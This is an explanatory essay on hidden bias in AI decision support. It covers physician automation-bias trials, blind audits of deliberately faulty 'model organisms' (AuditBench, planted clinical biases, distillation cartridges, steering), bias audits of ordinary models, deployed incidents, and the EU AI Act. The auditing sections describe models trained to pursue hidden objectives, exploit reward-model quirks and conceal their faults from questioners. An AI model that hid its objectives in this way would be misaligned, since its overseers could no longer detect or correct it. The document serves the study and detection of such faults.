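Other models may be able to judge advice that an expert can't easily judge, and a simple signal could then tell the expert when to look harder. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their earlier trial of flawed advice in Pakistan. They gave 72 doctors with training in AI six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, they planted serious errors in the advice. Half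 the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

The doctors with the extra signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points, so the signals may recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a benefit too small to matter. The same doctors got both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which signal helped.

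According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange in between. Averaging can hide a disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% would average 92% and give an orange light, even though one rating is well below 90%.

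GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from its own product. This probably did little harm here, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and the model might never have made them. In real use, the errors would be the model's own, and it would be more likely to repeat them when rating the advice.

The same concern applies to the other two models, because different models tend to share errors. Suppose two outside models each catch 80% of an adviser's errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss only 4%. But if all three models share half of the adviser's errors, the outside models catch none of that half. Even if each still catches 80% of the rest independently, both miss 52% of all errors. A bias could easily be shared. In the hiring test, five of seven models favoured women, and none showed an effect in the other direction.

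Even an unbiased second model might not help, because the traffic light depends on whether the recommendation seems sound, and any model may well rate a refusal based on an applicant's debt as sound. To expose the bias, the software would have to run a paired-case test on each application and warn the loan officer when the answer changes. Qazi and colleagues didn't test such a warning, which would also raise false alarms because models sometimes change their answers by chance.

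### Who judges first

If people anchor on the first answer they see, it makes sense for experts to commit to their own before seeing the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* draws this lesson from the skin disease study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It reports that doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, especially if the answer came with an explanation in words.

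In the preprint, among doctors who received explanations in words, the share classed as deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. But with two orders and four kinds of explanation, there were only about 19 doctors in each group, so the difference amounts to three or four people. The classification is also loose, because it includes any doctor who was right only in cases where the AI was right too. At the doctors' unaided accuracy of 11.5%, roughly three in four would have got every case with wrong advice wrong without looking at the advice. Once doctors in both orders had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to accuracy.

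Two other trials favour showing the advice early. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 general practitioners in England diagnosed nine simulated patients. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient any questions were right in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for those with no list. Doctors who saw a list only after making a diagnosis were right in 65%, which is not reliably better than no list. The lists came from an older program, not a generative model. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* mentions that early lists also helped in a second study, in Greece.

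Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 US doctors. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the doctor did, and 75% without AI. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

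These results conflict less than they seem to, because the advice differed in quality. Kostopoulou's lists always included the correct diagnosis and averaged 17 diseases in random order, so they couldn't push doctors towards one wrong answer. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87% by itself. When advice is that good, giving it more influence will usually raise average accuracy.

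CORA could correct a physician in 171 decisions and mislead one in 48. If showing CORA's answer first had made physicians 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it in both situations, they would have corrected 17 more answers and spoiled five more. In an experiment that plants errors in half the cases, the same change in behaviour could easily lower average accuracy. Whether it is better to show the model's answer first therefore depends on how good the model is, and on whether the hospital cares more about average accuracy or about catching the model's errors.

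Having experts make their own judgement before seeing the AI's also protects them less than might be expected, as the heart-sound experiment suggested. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who had already made an estimate moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's. An expert who first estimated 40% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically settle near 50%. Time pressure increased this shift.

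The model can also anchor on the expert. In Everett's trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the model the case without the doctor's view.

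*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further, proposing that a person and an AI assess the case independently and that a human who hasn't seen the AI's answer approve the final choice. It reports that this beats the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, in almost all practical applications with trained decision-makers. This would prevent the AI's advice from influencing the person's judgement, but it takes more staff time. It also suits a yes-or-no diagnosis better than a long analysis like the one for the farming cooperative, where the agent's influence came through many small choices.

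### Single errors and patterns across cases

The gains in these trials came from single cases that had one best answer. None of the trials showed that an aid helps reviewers notice a pattern across cases, such as a model rejecting slightly more applicants from one group.

Jabbour's experiment came closest, because the planted biases depended on a patient's age or weight. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions, and the published figures measure the accuracy of individual diagnoses, not whether anyone realised that age was driving the advice.

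Xu and colleagues trained their image model to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. When doctors used it, the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from about 4.5 percentage points to 2.7, although this change could be due to chance. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which a highly accurate tool also narrowed the gap, but a tool that was right only 47% of the time widened it. These results suggest that doctors can pass on a model's strengths and weaknesses to different groups of patients. Probably few of the doctors noticed the pattern, since each saw only a handful of cases.

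A biased loan refusal could pass every check described here. The explanation could accurately cite a high debt ratio, the source could be the bank's own lending policy, and three other models might all rate the refusal reasonable. An officer who judged the case before seeing the AI's recommendation might have been undecided, and so see no reason to object.

Having experts judge first leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the advice, an advantage these trials didn't explore. A bank could pool those records and count how often the model's advice turned an approval into a refusal for each group of applicants. Detecting a small bias this way would still take thousands of cases.

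## Blind tests of methods for finding hidden faults

A bank or hospital could hire an auditor to check a model for patterns that its own staff can't see. But if the auditor finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditor's methods are weak, and with an ordinary model nobody knows which. To test these methods, researchers train a model to have a known fault and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. They call it a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use in experiments.

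*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known early test. One team trained a model to exploit the supposed quirks of the scoring models used in post-training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Because the test involved only one model and four teams, it couldn't show which techniques work in general.

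### A benchmark of 56 faulty models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, scaled up this design by using many models and an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring a particular country. Some versions were trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, written as reports of past evaluations. Both kinds often described their fault when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a more thorough method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging disclosure gave 56 models.

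The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. Another model checks whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, so each figure in the table should be based on 896 audits.

| Tool given to the auditor, besides ordinary conversation | Audits that named the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
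| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor wrote such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. The gain therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts.

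The 58.0% is an average of very different results. With that tool, the auditor named the fault in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups of models trained on documents, which leaves an average of only about 31% for the models trained on conversations. The lower figure is probably the better guide for decision support, because a lending model that picks up a bias from old loan files learns it from examples of biased decisions rather than from documents describing the bias.

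Access to a model's internals helped less than the 2025 experiment might suggest. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the other models they made little difference or made results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the auditor failed to use. In some cases the auditor rarely called the tool, and in others it couldn't tell the evidence from noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

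Honesty steering, the worst tool in the table, has since improved greatly. It changes the model's activations by adding a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers. The original version adds the same amount everywhere. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used new examples to find the direction, and changed a token's activations only if they fell on the dishonest side of a threshold. With their tool, auditors named the fault in about 83% to 91% of audits, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% with no steering.

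They tested it only on the document-trained models, where the best black-box tool had already reached 83% to 87%. The result shows that a badly designed internal tool can miss what a good one would find. It is not yet evidence that looking inside a model works better than asking it many varied questions.

### Three planted clinical biases

Few of AuditBench's behaviours resemble the biases that worry hospitals. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three that do. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, choose aggressive treatment when the patient was young (19, 23 or 28), or choose a low dose when the patient was Asian.

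To check that a bias had taken hold, they used two sets of 50 multiple-choice questions for each bias, adapted from medical exams. The trigger set mentions the relevant group, and the counterfactual set changes the patient's sex, age or race. They then calculated two rates:

trigger rate = biased answers to trigger questions / all trigger questions

counterfactual rate = biased answers to counterfactual questions / all counterfactual questions

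A model has the intended bias only if the trigger rate is high and the counterfactual rate is low. If a model recommended aggressive treatment to everyone, its trigger rate would be high even though the patient's age did not affect its recommendations.

| Planted bias | Rates before training (trigger, counterfactual) | Rates required | Models that qualified | Biased answers whose reasoning used the factor |
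|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient, low dose | 26%, 24% | at least 60%, at most 30% | 61 of 162 | 79% |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 4%, 2% | at least 75%, at most 5% | 59 of 162 | 44% |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 30%, 23% | at least 60%, at most 30% | 43 of 279 | 9% |

The rates before training are above zero partly because the biased answer is sometimes correct. A trigger rate of 60% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Since the researchers tried 603 models and kept the 163 that passed, a few probably passed by luck and have a weaker bias than their rates in the table suggest.

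The auditor was a version of Google's Gemma 4. Wang and colleagues told it that the model might or might not be biased, and showed it ten of the model's answers. Three were to trigger questions, two to counterfactual questions and five to general medical questions. They matched the share of correct answers across these groups so that the auditor couldn't find the bias just by studying the mistakes. In the race audits, they also added random ethnicities to the general questions so that a mention of ethnicity wouldn't stand out. The auditor could then write its own cases for up to 15 turns. Another model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

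Race was the easiest bias to find and age the hardest, and the last column of the table suggests why. One of the race models chose the lowest dose for an Asian man and wrote that "genetic differences may affect the metabolism". An auditor who reads that knows to investigate race. The age models seldom mentioned age when they chose aggressive treatment, so an auditor can easily mistake their bias for a general preference for such treatment.

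The auditors did worst on the age models, although they put the most effort into them. Even on these models, they used only about four of their 15 turns. By the sample-size formula used earlier for loan approvals, about 40 questions per age group would be enough to detect a gap between 60% and 30%. An auditor who thought of varying the patient's age could therefore have measured the bias easily.

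Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor three white-box tools: honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens. The autoencoder breaks activations down into features with readable labels, and the lens estimates which words the model's internal activity is making more likely. All three tools improved the audits of the race models. In one case, the auditor without the lens had described the answers only as clinically unsound. The lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" near "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor using it correctly reported underdosing. Its average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

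On the age models, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points. The worst example began with a case about valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The steered model, unlike the unsteered one, wrongly mentioned lithium, another drug for bipolar disorder. The auditor then suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and in one audit spent all its remaining effort testing that idea. It never tested the patient's age, and its average score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

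The tools therefore helped most with the bias that was already easiest to find. This may be because when a model readily puts a factor into words, its activations also contain readable words for that factor. If so, these tools would add little for the biases a hospital most needs help finding.

### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's written reasoning takes the least effort of any audit method, and in the clinical test it worked well for race. Across the 163 models, those whose reasoning used the planted factor more often also tended to have higher black-box audit scores, with a correlation of 0.79. Much of that correlation could come from differences between the three biases, but it is consistent with the individual examples.

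The method works only if the model's written reasoning mentions the factor. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on answers, so the reasoning followed patterns already present in Llama. The unstated biases found in the loan test look more like the age bias than the race bias, so an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would probably have missed them.

Auditors can still use a chain of thought to identify possible faults to test. For example, if a model writes that a patient's race affects the dose, an auditor can check this with a paired-case test. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

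### How the training recipe affects the result

Wang and colleagues argue that an audit of a model organism, which is meant to test the auditing method, also tests how the organism was built.

The study compared two ways of planting each bias. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the biased answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to rate the biased answer above another one. Both can produce a model with the required bias, but supervised fine-tuning did more damage to the model's other abilities. The age-bias models made by supervised fine-tuning kept 74% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, while those made by DPO kept 88%. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a model that had lost a quarter of its medical accuracy, so auditors learn little about the models hospitals use by testing one like this.

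They reduced the damage further by blending the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

The model is fully biased at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0. For one age model, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but it began to weaken at lower values. On average, the blended age models that still qualified kept 92% of the original model's medical accuracy.

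Mixing ordinary conversations into the training, which other researchers had recommended, made the models' reasoning less natural. After training on one popular collection of these conversations, 11.1% of the models' solutions to maths problems contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. An auditing method could detect such a side effect, which is unrelated to bias.

These differences were correlated with how visible the bias was, but not always in the same direction. Race models with better medical accuracy mentioned race more often in their reasoning, and the Jacobian lens showed more words related to the bias in those models. The lens showed fewer such words in gender models that were better at general conversation. Something else about the training may explain these correlations, but they suggest that a researcher could make the same tool look better or worse by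 changing how the test models are built.

The problem also affects models that other researchers had already released. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that follow hidden rules about which cars to buy. The original training had taught them to answer only yes or no, and when the auditors asked one to explain its choice, it gave no reason. A test of whether auditors can learn from a model's explanations would fail on such a model, however good the method was. After retraining with DPO, the models followed the same rules but conversed better and reasoned more like the original.

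### Making a faint preference visible

Some biases appear only when a user raises a particular subject. For example, a model might name the owl whenever someone asks for its favourite animal but never mention owls otherwise, so an auditor who doesn't ask about animals would miss the bias.

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, start from the idea that such a preference still slightly changes the probabilities behind the model's other answers. Their method amplifies that change until it shows in the text:

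1. Take the original model from which somebody trained the suspect one, and freeze its weights.
2. Attach a "cartridge", a small block of trainable numbers that acts like extra text placed before every prompt.
3. Train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary prompts until the original model's probabilities match the suspect's as closely as possible. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.
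4. Give the original model, with the cartridge attached, to an auditor.

The method works because the cartridge is too small to copy everything. It has about 4 million numbers, while the model has 3 billion, so training concentrates on the strongest consistent difference between the two models. For the owl preference, the eight strongest components of that difference contained 86% of the bias but only 51% of the total change. The cartridge also has little capacity to copy the suspect model's tendency not to mention owls in answers to unrelated questions, so the preference appears more openly.

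Talaei and colleagues tested this with planted preferences for owls and for the soft drink Fanta. They ran 30 audits at each stage with each agent. The table shows the share of audits that named the exact preference.

| Planted preference | Model | Auditing agent | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Llama | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | Llama | AuditBench's agent | 13% | 30% |
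| Fanta | Llama | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | Llama | AuditBench's agent | 17% | 67% |
| Owls | Qwen | Petri | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta | Qwen | Petri | 8% | 47% |

Distilling the Fanta model into a complete second model worked less well. This copy stated the preference about as often when asked, but Petri found it in only 47% of audits. The best cartridge size was equivalent to 16 tokens of text. Smaller cartridges captured too little of the bias, and larger ones began to copy the model's restraint as well.

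The method also worked after further clean training. Talaei and colleagues took a model that preferred owls and trained it on maths problems, which raised its score on a maths test from 68.5% to 78.5%. The model still chose owls 92% of the time when asked, down from 94%. After distillation, 28 of 30 audits still identified the preference. This is encouraging for a hospital whose vendor has trained a model further for its own purposes.

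The method requires the original model and the suspect model's full output probabilities. A vendor that builds on an open model has both, but a hospital that pays for access to a commercial model usually has neither. The researchers also planted the preferences in a way that suited the method. They trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had a biased instruction before every prompt, and a cartridge sits in the same place as that instruction. A bias from old loan files enters differently and may consist of many weak associations instead of one strong one. Talaei and colleagues leave demographic stereotypes for future work.

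### Looking for bias inside ordinary models

The studies so far tested methods on planted faults. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, applied a white-box method to ordinary open models with no planted faults. They tested whether changing a model's internal representation of gender or race changes its decision when the text of the case stays the same.

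They first find a direction in the model's activations that separates, say, masculine from feminine language. They then give the model a loan application that doesn't state the applicant's gender and alter its activations:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the gender direction, and v̂ for v scaled to length one. ρ measures how much gender signal the application already carries, and subtracting ρv̂ removes it. The auditor then adds a chosen amount of gender signal, λ, from −1 (strongly masculine) to 1 (strongly feminine), and records how likely the model is to call the applicant a bad credit risk. The slope of a line through the results is the model's sensitivity to gender. If gender has no effect on the decision, the slope is zero.

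On 1,000 credit applications, a black-box test that stated the applicant's gender found a gap of 0.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. The white-box test found a sensitivity to gender of 5.1 points, with men rated as worse risks. In a second task, Saul-7B, a model for legal work, decided whether to convict defendants when the only evidence was a sample of their speech. Its conviction rate was less than 3 points higher for speakers of African American English than for speakers of mainstream white English, but the white-box test found a sensitivity to race of nearly 20 points.

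The model may treat real applicants less differently than these scores imply, because the slope estimates the effect of moving from a neutral signal to a strong one, and few real applications may carry so strong a signal. Cyberey and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect by changing only the text, removing the stated gender and adding first names. With names that official records list for only one sex, Llama's gap was 4.3 points, close to the white-box result. With all names that are at least 90% male or female, it was only 1.3 points. This supports the idea that the model has a sensitivity the ordinary test missed. Names given to only one sex may also differ in other ways, which could explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

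Two further checks support the method. The white-box test mostly found little bias in college admissions and medical questions, where black-box tests also found little, so it doesn't simply report bias everywhere. Steering hardly changed how much the model's credit decisions depended on other facts, such as credit history.

The court result is much less certain. When Cyberey and colleagues derived the race direction from a different set of texts, Saul-7B's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6. When they stated the defendant's race in the prompt, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. The model may react differently to the word "Black" than to dialect, as some models in the paired-case tests seemed to. A court considering this model would learn that race can affect its verdicts, but not which defendants would be harmed. To find that out, the court would have to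 test the model on cases written like its own files.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to blind tests is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than the faults that real models have.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because they are larger. Wang and colleagues required a gap of at least 30 percentage points between the trigger and counterfactual rates for age and race, while the natural biases found in hiring were typically 3 to 5 points. An auditor who asks a few questions may notice the large gap but has almost no chance of noticing the small one. Training a model on a single narrow fault can also leave traces in its activations that ordinary training wouldn't. Auditors also often know what kind of fault to look for. For example, Talaei and colleagues told the auditing tool Petri that the model had a hidden preference, though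 not what it was.

There are also reasons to expect accidental biases to be easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal the fault, and nobody trains a model to hide a bias that entered by accident. An accidental bias might also show up in many related ways, giving an auditor more chances to find it, while the planted ones are deliberately narrow.

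For small demographic biases, size probably matters most, so the success rates in these studies are likely too optimistic. The comparison between tools may carry over better, but the effect of the training recipe calls for caution there too. A more convincing test would start with a bias that a large paired-case test has already confirmed in an ordinary model, such as the preference for minority religions in loan decisions. Auditors who hadn't seen that result could then try to find the bias.

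Researchers who test a method on a model organism know the right answer, but the fault is artificial. In studies of ordinary models, such as the credit and court tasks or the automated search for loan and hiring biases, any fault that exists is real, but nobody can tell how many others the method missed.

### The cost of false alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench and all of the 163 clinical models have a planted fault, so an auditor who declared every model biased would never be wrong about whether a bias existed. The scoring in AuditBench is also generous, because an audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. A hospital that received such a list would have to check ten suspicions without knowing which was right.

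Talaei and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the audits of their owl and Fanta models, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those audits, it was the only bias reported. All of these models had a planted preference, so auditors may report this bias more or less often in models without one. The underlying model may itself favour nuclear energy, and auditing the original version in the same way would help to settle that.

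If one positive result is enough to judge a model biased, repeating the audit makes a false finding more likely, just as testing many features does. When each audit has a 25% chance of reporting the false preference, ten independent audits have a 94% chance of reporting it at least once. Talaei and colleagues instead look at how often separate audits report the same preference. But before distillation, Petri's audits of the Llama models reported the real preferences only 33% to 37% of the time, not far above the 25% for the false one. In 30 audits, a real preference would be reported about ten or eleven times and the false one seven or eight times. Distillation raises the rate for real preferences to between 70% and 100%, which makes them much easier to distinguish from the false one.

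False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. In an invented example, ten of 100 hospital models have a serious bias, and an audit flags 80% of the biased models and 25% of the others. It would flag eight biased models and about 22 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A hospital that withdrew every flagged model would lose much useful advice. One that had investigated several false alarms might take the next warning less seriously, even if it was correct.

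Checking a specific suspicion takes fairly little work, though. If an auditor reports ten suspicions, the hospital can run a paired-case test for each, with the threshold corrected for ten tests. In the loan example used earlier, detecting a gap of 4 percentage points would then take about 660 pairs per suspicion, or some 13,000 model answers for all ten. This works when the auditor names a factor that the hospital can vary between paired cases, such as the patient's age. If the auditor reports only that a model favours aggressive treatment, someone still has to work out which patients this affects.

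## Deployed systems: the record so far, and the audits required

The public record of generative models in professional use consists mostly of cases involving invented sources. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with similar inventions. In consulting, Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of a A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed references to works that did not exist.

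### Why the record favours visible errors

Invented citations are easy to prove because one example is enough, and somebody usually has a reason to look. For example, an opposing lawyer searches for the case, finds nothing and tells the judge.

Bias is much harder to expose than a visible error. Suppose a model that helps lawyers value injury claims tends to slightly undervalue manual workers' claims. Each client gets a plausible figure, and the other side has no reason to complain about paying less. The Deloitte case shows how an inquiry can stop at the visible error. The firm corrected the references, and the government department said the recommendations stood, but checking footnotes could not show whether the model had also biased the analysis. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to whether bias or visible error is more common.

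People sue over suspected bias, but they need evidence of a pattern. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and alleged that its screening tools discriminated against him. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. The ruling didn't decide whether the tools were biased, which Workday denies. The case concerns automated screening in general rather than a generative model.

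Field studies could fill the gap because researchers choose what to measure, but so far they have mostly measured average benefits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an OpenAI-based tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is good evidence that the tool helped, but independent physicians identified the errors by rating individual visits, so they could easily have missed a bias that showed only across many patients.

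*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and more of the people hired were still in the job after a month. Those averages can't show whether the agent asked some kinds of applicant more helpful questions than others. The British government's 2025 trial of Microsoft's Copilot provides even less evidence about bias, because its headline result was that 20,000 civil servants thought the tool saved them 26 minutes a day.

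The most serious case in which people have blamed AI advice is still disputed. In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. US forces were using Palantir's Maven targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Nobody has shown that a biased model contributed to the strike. If the press reports are right, the problems were old data and too little checking, which would be dangerous even with an unbiased model.

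### What a safety test covers

A hospital can learn something about a model before using it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test of harm from medical advice. The test uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties.

Eight language models proposed actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions. Three physicians then rated every action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and how serious the harm would be. A tested model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it left out a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

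Among 31 models, the worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 8.7%. Doing nothing was worse than following any of them, since a hypothetical model that only reassured the patient would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors and 50.2% of harmful errors of all grades. The test's design explains part of the figure for severe errors, because choosing actions at random would have produced 63.9% omissions. The result is still a concern for anyone who relies on human review, because a doctor can reject a dangerous drug that the model suggests but would have to notice unprompted that it had left out a test.

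The overall safety score works like this:

harm in one case = weighted sum of its errors, but never more than the weight of one severe error

safety in one case = 1 − harm / weight of one severe error

Average scores across all cases ranged from 46.1% for o1 mini to 69.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of 30 cases, ten physicians in general internal medicine, who could use reference works but not AI, scored 9.7 percentage points lower than the best model and 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The comparison slightly disadvantages the physicians, because other generalists had found these questions difficult enough to send to a specialist. However, doctors are also likely to want help with such questions.

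A hospital can't infer these scores from a model's general reputation. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with one test of scientific reasoning and 0.64 with a ranking based on users' preferences, so each accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety. Scores on a standard set of medical exam questions did not reliably predict safety.

Caution was also a poor guide to safety. Models that recommended only a few clearly appropriate actions tended to omit necessary ones, and models that recommended almost everything also did badly. When Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-5, one of the more restrained models, to be less restrained, its safety score rose. A hospital that instructs its model to list only a few safe options could therefore make its advice more dangerous.

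The advice improved when other models revised it. The five best teams of three models scored 8.0 points higher than the five best single models, and teams of models from different companies did better than teams made up of copies of one model. Picking the best teams from many combinations probably exaggerates the gain somewhat.

None of this tests for hidden bias. Wu and colleagues did not vary the patient's income or ethnicity, and a model's average can hide a difference between groups. If a model made severe errors in 8% of cases for one group and 12% for another of equal size, its overall rate would be a respectable 10%. Detecting that gap would take about 880 cases in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for loan approvals, and the whole benchmark has only 100.

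The way the researchers built the list of actions could also hide a fault that models share. If all eight models overlooked a necessary medical test, it might not be on the list, and a model's score wouldn't drop for omitting it. Specialists checked the cases and rated the options, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. The evaluation also covers the model alone, on outpatient questions, without the hospital's own instructions or a doctor deciding what to do with the advice. A good score is a sensible condition for considering a model, but the other tests are still needed.

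### The European Union's AI Act

The law might require those other tests. The EU's AI Act covers many of the uses discussed so far. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components of products among the high-risk uses. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the high-risk requirements also cover medical devices that contain AI.

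As of December 2026, however, those requirements do not yet apply. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the law to postpone them. They will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest remain unfinished. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues that the amendment mostly bought time.

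When the requirements apply, six of them will be relevant to hidden bias. The table draws on the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

| Article | What it requires | How a hidden bias could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 9, testing | Tests before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance | The provider may measure only average performance |
| 10, data | Examination of training and test data for possible biases, and steps to reduce them | The bias may come from data the provider can't see, or from data that looks harmless |
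| 12, records | Automatic logging of events | Logs reveal a pattern only if somebody compares groups |
| 13, information | Details of accuracy and, "when appropriate", of performance for particular groups | A provider may decide that group figures aren't appropriate |
| 14, oversight | Means for people to understand, question and override the output | The overseer may see only single cases |
| 15, robustness | Suitable accuracy, and protection against faults and attacks such as data poisoning | Slanted advice may be accurate on average and involve no attack |

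The duty to examine data is the most promising of these. The European Commission's *Article 10* refers explicitly to biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination. A bank that fine-tunes a model on old loan files would have to look for signs that its officers had been stricter with one district. A company that builds a CV tool on another company's commercial model would find this harder, because it seldom has the pretraining data. The amended Act requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide, which may help.

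Companies that do no training of their own could still find a bias during testing if they included paired cases. But the articles on testing and data don't require paired cases, and the Act doesn't limit how much unequal treatment is acceptable. The unfinished standards could add both the requirement and the limit. Until they do, a provider could comply without finding a hidden bias.

The human oversight requirement fits the evidence least well. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who supervise a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is desirable, but training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should address the risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

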